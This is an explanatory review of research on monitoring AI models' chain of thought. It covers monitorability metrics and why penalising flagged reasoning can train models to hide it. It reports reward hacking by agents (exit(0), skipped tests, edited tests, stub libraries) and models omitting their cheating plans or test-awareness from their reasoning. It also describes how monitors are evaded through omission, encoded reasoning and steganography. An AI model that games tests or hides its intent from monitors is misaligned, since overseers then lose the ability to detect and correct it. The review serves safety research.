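# Hidden reasoning under monitor pressure in small and frontier AI models

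## How reasoning is monitored and how training can hide it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The chain of thought is ordinary text, written one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in which the model may restate the problem, try an approach, notice a mistake and start over. Older chat models also wrote such text when users asked them to think step by step. But developers had trained those models to make everything they wrote look helpful and harmless, including the chain of thought, so it was weak evidence about anything else. With reasoning models, developers mostly leave the chain of thought ungraded and reward the answer or action that follows.

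Developers train models to reason by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader, often a set of automatic tests, gives each attempt a score called the reward. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Because the reward applies to the whole attempt, a program that passes its tests reinforces all the tokens that led up to it, including perhaps thousands of tokens of reasoning that the grader never checked. Output supervision is training that grades only the final answer or action, and never the chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare a chain of thought under such training to a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Training shapes both only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer, so both can contain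 things the grader would have penalized in the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. A model told to fix a program until its tests pass may find that it can disable the tests and still get full reward, because the grader checks only whether the test run passes. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives examples from the company's own training runs in which the model stated its plan explicitly ("Let's hack"). A person checking ten thousand lines of new code could easily miss the trick, but the stated plan is much easier to spot.

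A monitor is a model or rule that reads the chain of thought, the actions or both, and flags misbehaviour. It can be as crude as a list of forbidden words, though researchers more often use a second language model with instructions on what to look for. The developer decides whether a flag blocks the action, replaces it with a safer one, or triggers a closer review.

### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's misbehaviour from its chain of thought. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues stress that it depends on both the model and the monitor. For example, if a model writes out all its reasoning in French but the monitor can't process French, monitorability is low.

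High monitorability also does not require a complete record of the model's thinking. A later post, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a model that does long multiplication and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can do that multiplication itself can still follow the working.

The usual score is a product of two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

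The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving attempts that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean attempts that it does not flag. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are hacks, and the monitor flags 90 of the hacks and 45 of the 900 clean attempts. The rates are 0.90 and 0.95, and the score is their product, 0.855. Flagging attempts by coin toss would score 0.25. Flagging everything would score 0, and so would flagging nothing, even though flagging nothing would be right for 90% of these attempts. Guan and colleagues chose the product partly because cheating rates differ between models and change during training. Accuracy and similar measures shift with the cheating rate even when the monitor is no better or worse.

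METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, built a detector that does very well on this scale. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR gave models math problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. A second model, which never saw the clue, judged from the problem, the reasoning and the output whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the solver had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the attempts made without one, for a product of 0.955.

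Researchers can't always tell whether a single attempt shows the behaviour they are monitoring for. If they add a hint to a four-option question and the model picks the hinted option, it may have followed the hint or reached that answer on its own. Guan and colleagues therefore compare runs with and without the hint. If the model picks that option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the matching answers. A monitor that attributes that share to the hint receives a perfect score for its true positive rate. This standard is lenient. In their worked example, the hint actually causes 94% of the matching answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the true cases and still score perfectly. Later work, such as *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), uses both the product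 and this variant. Scores from different studies still depend on which monitor and tasks the researchers used.

### Why a penalty can favour hiding

Because a monitor can spot hacks, its verdict can be used in the reward to discourage them. Monitor pressure is training that lowers the reward when a monitor flags the chain of thought. An example with invented figures illustrates the problem. Honest work on a task succeeds 30% of the time, while a hack always passes the tests. The monitor flags 95% of hacks whose plan is stated in the chain of thought and 5% of hacks whose plan is not. Success adds 1 to the reward and a flag subtracts 1. In this simplified example, the monitor never flags honest work.

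| Strategy | Passes | Flagged | Expected reward, no penalty | Expected reward, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Open hack | 100% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Hidden hack | 100% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Without the penalty, open and hidden hacks earn the same reward, so training favours neither. The penalty reduces the reward for open hacks to less than that for honest work, as the developer intended, but barely changes the reward for hidden ones. Training therefore favours obfuscation, a learned change that removes signs of misbehaviour from the chain of thought while the misbehaviour continues. In the best-known case, an OpenAI experiment from March 2025, a penalised model kept cheating and its monitor missed almost all of it.

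A heavier penalty is a poor remedy. The hidden hack starts with a lead of 0.70 over honest work, and each extra unit of penalty reduces that lead by only 0.05, so honest work becomes the better strategy only once the penalty exceeds 14. If the monitor also flags honest work 5% of the time, no penalty is large enough, because every increase penalizes both strategies equally.

Training may not find a strategy even if it would earn a high reward, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only attempts that the model actually produces. Suppose a hidden hack appears once in a thousand attempts and the algorithm compares sixteen attempts at each task. About 98% of tasks will then have no hidden hack, and on those tasks the penalty pushes the model from open hacking towards honest work, as the developer intended. But a long enough run will probably produce the hidden hack eventually, and each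 reward for it makes the next one more likely.

Guan and colleagues penalised a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell slightly on only one of their 13 evaluations. They suspect that the topics seldom came up in training, so the penalty rarely applied.

A model also gains nothing by hiding a hack if it gets as much reward from honest work. In the example, honest work would match the hidden hack if it succeeded 95% of the time, and would be the better option above that rate. An experiment on tasks that a model can mostly solve may therefore produce no obfuscation, and that result may not carry over to tasks it usually fails.

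### Four kinds of hiding

The simplest way for a model's reasoning to go undetected by a monitor is for the model to leave out a motive. A model that switches off the tests may write several paragraphs of plausible debugging without mentioning them. The thought that led it to switch them off is missing from the text, rather than written in a code or cipher, and may have taken place in the activations.

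Encoded reasoning is step-by-step computation in a form that looks odd and that a reader cannot follow. A monitor cannot recover the content, but it can treat the odd text as a warning.

Steganographic messaging means hiding information the writer already knows in innocent-looking text, such as a date in a letter. Steganographic reasoning is much more demanding because the model has to carry out a step-by-step computation inside text that appears to be about something else. It must write each intermediate result in disguise, read it back and use it for the next step, while keeping the cover text plausible.

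| | Hidden computation runs through the text | Text looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a motive out | No | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | Yes | No |
| Steganographic messaging | No | Yes |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes |

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) draw these distinctions in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, and the title gives their main finding. They also note that an earlier study used "steganographic" for what they class as encoded reasoning, so readers of this literature have to check what a model did before trusting the label.

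The distinction matters most for one safety argument. If a dangerous task needs long written working, and no such working appears in the chain of thought, a developer can infer that the model is not doing the task. Leaving out a motive does not defeat that inference, because the working would still have to appear. Encoded working would look strange, and a hidden message does not do any of the working. Schulz and colleagues argue that steganographic reasoning is the possibility a developer must rule out.

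### Load-bearing reasoning

That argument assumes that some tasks require load-bearing reasoning, which is written reasoning that the model needs in order to reach its answer. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed in a late layer can return to an early layer only through a token that the model writes and then reads. A computation with more successive steps than the stack can hold must therefore pass through the text. The architecture doesn't require this text to be readable by people. Korbak and colleagues add the empirical premise that models trained on human writing tend by default to use text as people do, which makes it readable.

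In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish a chain of thought that a model uses to work out its answer from one that merely rationalises an answer it could have given at once. In one experiment, they asked Gemini models to solve a hard question in one science while making their reasoning appear to be about another. METR, which repeated the experiment with other companies' models, reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro could not evade the monitors without becoming significantly less accurate.

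METR kept the 152 of 546 graduate-level science questions on which written reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by more than 50%, and got similar results with two Claude models and GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini, though weaker than the models it monitored, scored 0.82 at separating disguised from ordinary reasoning, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

METR's work with clues supports the same conclusion. Among 21,272 attempts in which the clue was too complicated to use without written reasoning, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated another of the Google DeepMind experiments on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without saying so. Their answers matched hints that needed calculation hardly more often than expected by chance,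 and when they did follow these hints, they wrote out the calculation. Dhoot and Hao concede that the models may not have followed the harder hints because they could not decode them, or were less inclined to, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

All these experiments relied on instructions or hints, and none trained a model to hide its reasoning, which limits what they can establish about monitor pressure. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between models needing to think out loud and merely tending to, and much of the openness that researchers observe may be only a tendency. Dhoot and Hao found that models concealed their use of a hint in fewer than 30% of cases, even where they could have decoded it silently. Models might stop disclosing such hints if training penalized them for it.

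Load-bearing reasoning also protects less than it may seem to, because the text only has to contain the computation, and a decision to cheat may need hardly any. In one of Guan and colleagues' test environments, all the tools fail, and the model only has to claim that it finished the job to misbehave. They found misbehaviour there that left no trace in the reasoning, whereas nearly all the apparent misses they examined in their other tests of misbehaviour were due to wrong labels.

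Which tasks require written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the models that Dhoot and Hao tested needed written working to multiply long numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, this newer OpenAI model can complete half the time without written reasoning. The estimate is about 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. It is rough because Astra scored close to the maximum on ten of the benchmarks, and the analysis had to add ten hypothetical harder ones on which it assumed Astra would score zero. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that told it to evade monitoring. The model still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require.

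### What "scale" refers to

Small scale here means training runs that academics can afford, mostly on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with about 4 to 120 billion parameters. Frontier scale means a leading lab's own models, training environments and amount of reinforcement learning. The two scales differ in several ways at once, and each difference affects a different part of the reward calculation.

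OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that a model with more parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, does more computation per token, which leaves more room for reasoning it doesn't write down. A larger model may also solve more tasks honestly, and so have less to gain from a hack.

The more reinforcement learning a model goes through, the more attempts it makes, and the more likely it is to find a rare hidden hack and be rewarded for it. Long training may also make the reasoning harder to read, even when the reward doesn't include a monitor. Length limits encourage a model to compress its reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues worry that heavy training on outcomes alone lets the text drift away from the human writing it started from.

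Toy environments are less realistic than frontier training. A toy task with one planted loophole makes hacking frequent and easy to label, but the hack may take so little thought that the model doesn't need its reasoning to carry it out. Frontier training mixes many kinds of task, and a behaviour that the monitor penalises may come up in few of them.

The remaining part is the capability gap between the model and the monitor, which determines the two flag rates in the table. A monitor much weaker than the model may miss a hidden hack that a stronger monitor would catch. An academic can pair a small model with a far more capable monitor, but a laboratory training its best model has no stronger model to use and may prefer a weaker one that it trusts.

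### The recommendation to preserve readable reasoning

In March 2025, OpenAI advised developers against applying strong optimisation pressure to the chains of thought of frontier models. The broader recommendation to preserve readable reasoning comes from a position paper that Korbak and colleagues published that July. Its authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several research groups, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among its endorsers.

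*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that readable reasoning is a by-product of current training methods and that developers could lose it by grading the chain of thought directly. Training the final answer may also affect the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both, and new architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything. The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when making training and release decisions. For instance, developers could return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls.

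The recommendation is conditional, since Korbak and colleagues allow that a method which greatly improved a model's behaviour might justify a small loss of monitorability. In a post introducing *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, they also describe the approach as a medium-term measure that might not scale to superintelligence. The industry has adopted the recommendation, at least in words. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) repeats the call for research, common measures and the use of monitorability in deployment decisions, and OpenAI has since committed to reporting monitorability results for its new frontier reasoning models. Korbak and colleagues could not say what kinds of pressure, or how much, would make a chain of thought too unreliable to monitor, and they left that question to experiment.

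## OpenAI's experiment with a penalty on flagged reasoning

The best-known experiment on monitor pressure comes from OpenAI. In March 2025, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues there published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which reports two studies that readers often treat as one. In the detection study, the researchers watched a frontier model cheat during its ordinary training and measured how well a monitor detected the cheating, without letting the monitor affect the reward. In the penalty experiment, they included the monitor's verdict in an agent's reward and compared that agent with one whose reward did not include it.

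This 2025 result comes from old models. OpenAI places the model it monitored in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, which were among its earliest reasoning models and are several generations behind GPT-6 Astra.

### Detecting hacks in ordinary training

For each programming task, the agent received a partly written code repository and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass. A unit test is a short program that checks one piece of the code. The agent then alternated between writing reasoning and taking actions, such as opening or editing a file.

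During training, the agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all of its environments. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the paper, identifies them as exit(0) and raise SkipTest. The first ends a program immediately and reports success, so the tests appear to have passed even though they never finished. The second is a signal programmers use to make a testing tool skip a test. The hacking rate rose sharply after each discovery and fell only when the team noticed the hack and fixed the bug that allowed it.

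Other hacks were specific to one task. In one case, the agent decompiled files left in the environment by accident and found the solution in them. In another, it wrote code that searched for the test file at runtime and read the expected value from it. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a task that involved working around pandas, a data-analysis library. The agent built an empty imitation of pandas and replaced 19 project files with non-functional stand-ins until the tests passed.

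OpenAI used GPT-4o, an older chat model, as the monitor and gave it a simple prompt. It was weaker than the agent and did no extended reasoning of its own. One version read the agent's reasoning, actions and final output, while another read only the actions and final output. The reported recall, or share of hacks caught, was about 95% with the reasoning and about 60% without it.

The better monitor read both the reasoning and the actions, though summaries often present these figures as a comparison of one against the other. The 35-point gap is therefore what the reasoning added to the actions, and it doesn't show how well a monitor would do with the reasoning alone. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, so the figures can't be converted into the product score that later studies use. OpenAI's chart shows hardly any hacks that the action-only monitor caught and the other monitor missed.

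A likely reason for the gap is that the commands also have legitimate uses, such as ending a program early or skipping a test. The code alone may therefore not show whether the agent meant to cheat, but a written plan to get around the tests usually does. OpenAI expects the gap to widen as agents take more complex actions.

Even this use of a monitor may put some pressure on the reasoning. If engineers fix only the hacks that the monitor finds, the hacks it misses continue to earn reward. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but said they had found no evidence of it so far. Korbak and colleagues extend the worry to a series of training runs, where each round of repairs could favour models whose hacks do not show up in the reasoning.

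### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

A monitor that catches 95% of hacks is an obvious candidate for a training signal. To test its use in training, the researchers built a simpler setting than the one where they had monitored the frontier model.

| | Detection work | Penalty experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Frontier model in training | Less advanced model |
| Hacks | Many kinds, found by the agent | An easy one, editing the tests |
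| What the monitor reads | Reasoning, actions and final output | Reasoning only |
| Use of the verdict | Information for the researchers | Part of the reward |

The agent could pass by changing the test cases, although it was instructed not to. The researchers could count these hacks without relying on the monitor, because a simple check of the files reveals them. This let them tell whether the agent had stopped cheating or had only stopped writing about it.

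OpenAI deliberately hid the agent's actions from the monitor to study pressure on the reasoning in isolation. It acknowledges that this kind of hack could go undetected only because the monitor couldn't see what the agent did. A monitor that saw the edits would have caught nearly all of these hacks.

In the baseline run, the reward depended only on whether the tests passed. In the penalised run, an attempt earned 1 if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag, and 0 otherwise. Cheating that the monitor flagged therefore earned the same reward as an honest attempt that failed.

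The baseline agent learned to cheat, and cheated more as training went on. The penalised agent at first completed more tasks properly than the baseline agent and cheated no more often. Later in training, it began to write harmless-looking reasoning and then cheat without having explicitly reasoned about it.

*The Most Forbidden Technique* attributes the delay to the difficulty of finding a way to fool the monitor. In both runs, the share of proper solutions eventually fell as hacks replaced them.

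At the end of training, the penalised agent still cheated fairly often, though less than the baseline agent, and the monitor caught almost none of it. OpenAI presents these results as curves without percentages, so the following example uses invented figures. Suppose the baseline agent hacks in 60 of 100 attempts and the monitor flags 54 of them, while the penalised agent hacks in 40 and the monitor flags 1. Cheating falls by a third, but undetected cheating rises from 6 attempts to 39, and the monitor's true positive rate drops from 0.90 to 0.025. A developer without an independent count of hacks would see flags fall from 54 to 1 while the tests continued to pass, and would probably conclude that the penalty had worked.

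The researchers also tried using the monitor after training instead of during it. In this method, called rejection sampling, they drew several attempts from the baseline agent and discarded those that the monitor flagged. Rejection sampling does not change the agent's parameters, so it cannot teach the agent to hide anything. For some intermediate amounts of training, it seems to have produced more proper solutions than the penalty did. It helped little after long training, probably because the baseline agent by then produced few honest attempts to choose from.

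### Omission rather than hidden computation

OpenAI published an example from each run. The baseline agent wrote that it could skip all the tests by adding a short function to a settings file, then added it. The penalised agent wrote several paragraphs about why a counter in a program had the wrong value and which function to correct. It then replaced the check in the test with a line that does nothing.

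The second passage is hard to follow and includes the odd phrase "Depurate differently", but most of it reads as a real attempt to find the bug rather than as a code. It is in the clipped style that reasoning models often use, and a reader who knew the program could follow it. At the very end, the agent mentions two options, correcting the function or having the "test adapted to behavior". The second is a vague description of what it went on to do. In this example, at least, the agent got past the monitor with a brief, vague mention of its plan after a lot of ordinary debugging.

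Schulz and colleagues point out that nobody showed that the suppressed reasoning did any computation. Deleting a line from a test doesn't require a long calculation, and a model can probably decide to do it within its activations. The text about cheating that disappeared may have been a by-product of the decision rather than a step towards it. If so, training could remove that text without lowering the agent's reward from the tests.

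The experiment is therefore evidence of omission rather than steganographic reasoning, so it does not undermine the safety argument based on the absence of written working.

A further experiment could test whether the agent needed any of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a chain of thought and checking whether the final output changes. Schulz and colleagues used a version of this method, corrupting one value in a trace to see whether the error carried through to later steps. With OpenAI's baseline agent, researchers could delete the sentences about cheating before the agent acts. If the agent hacked just as often, it did not need those sentences to hack.

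Omitting the plan is still a serious problem for developers who rely on stated intent, because the detection work showed that a monitor is much more effective when it can read the plan.

### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the reasoning unpenalised, given the penalty's early benefit and the later hiding. For a time, the penalty produced a more capable agent that did more of its work honestly. A developer who doesn't apply it gives up that improvement but keeps reasoning that a monitor can still use. The researchers call the lost improvement a monitorability tax.

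OpenAI grants that light pressure can produce more capable and better-behaved models. A developer might avoid the tax by applying the penalty briefly and stopping before the hiding begins, but would have to know when to stop. In real training there is usually no independent count of cheating to show when the monitor has started to fail. OpenAI therefore advises against strong supervision, and calls for "extreme caution" even with light supervision, until researchers understand such pressure better.

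The tax includes more than the lost training signal. Reasoning costs money to generate, so companies have a commercial reason to shorten it. Unrestricted reasoning may also contain material that a company does not want its customers to see, although many customers like to read how a model reached its answer. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up the reasoning for users, which leaves the original untouched. *The Most Forbidden Technique* proposes showing the full text if a check finds it safe and a summary otherwise. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend for or against showing reasoning to users. If they can see it, users could report problems they notice, but the company might come under pressure to train the reasoning to look presentable.

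OpenAI later used the term "monitorability tax" for a different trade-off in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which compared larger models that reason briefly with smaller ones that reason at length. The smaller model can come close to the larger one's capability and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computation to answer. The tax in that study is the extra computation, along with any small loss of capability. A developer incurs it by choosing to run the smaller model, rather than by forgoing a training method as in the 2025 experiment.

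*The Most Forbidden Technique* argues for extending the advice to a general rule against training on the output of any method used to inspect a model's thinking, because each such use teaches the model to defeat the method. Korbak and colleagues make only a conditional recommendation, and warn that a fixed commitment to current practice might rule out kinds of supervision that could make models safer. The OpenAI experiment cannot settle this disagreement because it tried only one kind of supervision. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, adds that leaving the reasoning alone does not guarantee that it will reveal deception, because a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose not to write its deception down.

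### How far the result reaches

The design is strong because it includes a baseline. Both agents faced the same tasks and the same easy hack, but only one agent's reward included the monitor's verdict. The difference in hiding between them is therefore good evidence that the penalty caused the hiding, which observing a single production run could not establish. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, also quoted in the commentary, says people had speculated since at least 2023 that training away bad thoughts would produce hidden ones. OpenAI saw this happen when it tested the idea with its own models and training methods.

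The experiment's simplifications make it hard to tell how often the same thing would happen in production. The most important is that the monitor couldn't see the agent's actions. A developer who wanted to penalise cheating would normally let the monitor see them, and editing the tests would then be a poor strategy. Critics conclude that the experiment made hiding unrealistically easy. Others reply that under pressure the reasoning would stop being useful to the monitor, so a monitor that read everything would do no better than one that read only the actions. Both could be right, depending on the hack. A monitor that reads everything should discourage cheating that is visible in the actions. But if the actions don't reveal the cheating, as with a subtle fault in thousands of lines of code, the agent has the same reason to leave its intent out of its reasoning as it had in the experiment.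 Neither side had tested a full monitor on a hack that is hard to see.

The reward rule may also have encouraged cheating. Suppose the agent can never solve a task honestly, and the monitor catches 95% of open hacks and 5% of hidden ones. Under OpenAI's rule, honest failure earns 0 and an open hack earns 0.05 on average, so the agent still gains by trying one. If a caught hack scored −1 instead, the average for an open hack would fall to −0.90, and the agent might give up hacking before it discovered hidden hacks. Hidden hacks would still earn 0.90 on average, so the harsher rule would help only by making their discovery less likely. The experiment did not test this.

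Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, thought the main lesson was about training against a static monitor, one that does not change as the agent learns, such as GPT-4o with a fixed prompt. Korbak and colleagues propose training monitors against agents that try to hide their misbehaviour, which might make hiding harder to learn. The agent might just as easily still learn to hide, only later and in ways that are harder to detect. The 2025 results don't show which would happen.

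The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one developer, an agent that OpenAI did not release, and private training environments, so outsiders cannot rerun the experiment or vary the monitor and the penalty. OpenAI's charts show a single curve for each condition, so readers cannot tell how much the timing or extent of hiding would vary between runs. Such variation may explain why one model did not fit the trend in OpenAI's later comparison of model sizes, where it trained each model only once.

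Academics have since reproduced the hiding in models of about 4 billion parameters, so it is less likely to be a quirk of OpenAI's agent. Later evidence from frontier models is mixed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion that a small amount of accidental grading probably did little damage. But a Google report quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run in which the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

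## Reasoning graded by accident in production training

OpenAI's experiment deliberately included a monitor's verdict in the reward. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each since reported training in which the reward accidentally depended, or could have depended, on the chain of thought. These accidents can serve as natural experiments on what happens when a company grades reasoning in its own training.

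It is easy to grade a model's reasoning by accident. A frontier model trains in many environments, each made up of tasks and the code that scores attempts at them. The record of one attempt, called an episode or a trajectory, contains both the reasoning and the answer, so a grader that receives the whole record sees both. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* speculates that many teams at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this error.

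### Google's penalty for shortcuts

The clearest sign of hiding comes from a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The post is about Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model, but it is unclear whether this small run used Argon or another model.

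It is also unclear whether the two percentages are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, as Cheng's account treats them, or of all its attempts. The table shows both cases, assuming the number of attempts stayed the same. The figure of 300 open shortcuts in the lower half is invented, because it cannot be calculated from the percentages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **If shares of shortcuts (per 1,000 original shortcuts)** | | |
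| Open | 888 | 346 |
| Hidden | 112 | 198 |
| Total | 1,000 | 544 |
| **If shares of attempts (per 1,000 attempts)** | | |
| Open | 300 | 117 |
| Hidden | 112 | 364 |
| Total | 412 | 481 |

If the percentages are shares of shortcuts, the penalty partly worked, because the model took 46% fewer shortcuts overall, although the number it hid rose by 77%. If they are shares of attempts, hidden shortcuts more than tripled, and total shortcuts also rose unless the model was taking open shortcuts in more than 41% of its attempts before the penalty.

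Hidden shortcuts increased in both cases, so counting only open ones would have overstated the improvement. The same pattern was stronger in OpenAI's experiment, where the monitor ended up catching almost none of the cheating. If Google's figures are shares of shortcuts, the model still discussed 64% of its remaining shortcuts openly. A shorter run or a weaker penalty could explain Google's milder result.

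### Anthropic's exposed episodes

Anthropic reported a larger accident in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected environments covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science, engineering and mathematics problems. The reward code in some of these environments included a preference model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them.

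The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's review of the OpenAI accident gives the 8% figure for all three models, but Anthropic reported it for Mythos Preview, so the shares for the other two may differ.

Redwood Research also describes two earlier exposures. Graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. A separate error in training Opus 4.6 exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, where Redwood thinks they may have had more influence. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimated that reasoning had leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes for the later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

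Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In its most direct test of the reasoning text, Anthropic replaced the model's working on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. If the model had been storing intermediate results in peculiar wording, the paraphrase should have destroyed them and lowered its score. The test is good evidence against encoded or steganographic reasoning in mathematics. It cannot detect omission, the kind of hiding that OpenAI's penalty had produced, because a paraphrase of reasoning that leaves out a motive will leave it out too.

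Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning, so its safety argument allows for omissions. The argument relies instead on Anthropic's expectation that load-bearing reasoning, meaning any sophisticated step-by-step work by Mythos Preview, would appear in the text. Anthropic concedes that some misbehaviour, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may not need such work.

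Other tests did find that the model's written reasoning left things out. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining the model's internal workings showed it suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which the model had to continue work where it had apparently begun to sabotage research. When it continued the sabotage, its outputs contradicted its reasoning much more often than was the case for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

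Those two models had trained with the same grading error, so exposure alone is a poor explanation for the difference in results, unless it affected far fewer of their episodes. Mythos Preview is also more capable and may need to write less down.

A reader commenting on Redwood's article wondered whether the model reasons differently in software engineering, which the error did not affect, than in the three areas it did. A difference would suggest that the error changed the model's reasoning, but would not prove it, because the areas differed before the accident too, and habits learned in one can spread to others.

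Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do. He guesses that this is largely due to Anthropic's training, but that the accidents are not the main cause. He suspects that Claude does not distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its output, so training the output also shapes the reasoning. He expects such training to change mainly what a model tends to write down, rather than its ability to do complex work without writing it down.

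### OpenAI's misdirected graders

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded reasoning after it built a system to detect training on the chain of thought and ran it on past training. Some graders, which were language models that scored whole transcripts, had received the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories.

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, saw an early draft of OpenAI's account and then reviewed the evidence for that conclusion. OpenAI added information to the account in response to the group's questions.

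OpenAI compared the scores of a grader that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly, so seeing the reasoning had no more effect than a small change of wording. But this comparison can miss small effects. If a change of wording alters 3% of scores, an effect on 1% of them could go unnoticed. Redwood suggests a more sensitive measure, which would average the difference in scores over many prompts and divide it by the normal spread of rewards in training.

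The other evidence comes from the trained models, whose monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the accident had not affected the score. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the chain of thought, to see how much grading it takes to change the text. The amounts of training it used did not change the properties it tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. In all but one of the experiments, OpenAI graded the reasoning in more samples than the accident had affected in any released model. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but points out that other properties may change faster.

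The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. The figure is a personal judgement, not a calculation. Much of the remaining concern is about disclosures so rare that their loss would not show up in either line of evidence.

Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote in 0.1% of the affected trajectories that it had power-seeking goals, and the grader lowered its score only in those cases. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 trajectories per million. The review gives a figure ten times higher because of an arithmetic error. The model could then learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The comparison of graders would be too coarse to detect the lower scores, and the monitorability score could stay constant because it does not measure this kind of disclosure.

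OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly concerning. Whether 15 in a million is enough to teach a model anything depends on the total amount of training. OpenAI keeps that amount confidential, but Redwood suspects it was enormous.

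If the scenario happened, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, since the plan would appear in its reasoning. But developers would lose an early warning about the model's goals. They could release a misaligned model without knowing it, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem.

### Exposure to a grader and penalties for disclosure

Among these accidents, only Google's visibly led a model to hide its reasoning. How the grader used the reasoning matters more here than how many episodes exposed it. A grader can read thousands of words about disabling tests and still base its score entirely on the final program, in which case the model loses no reward by reasoning openly.

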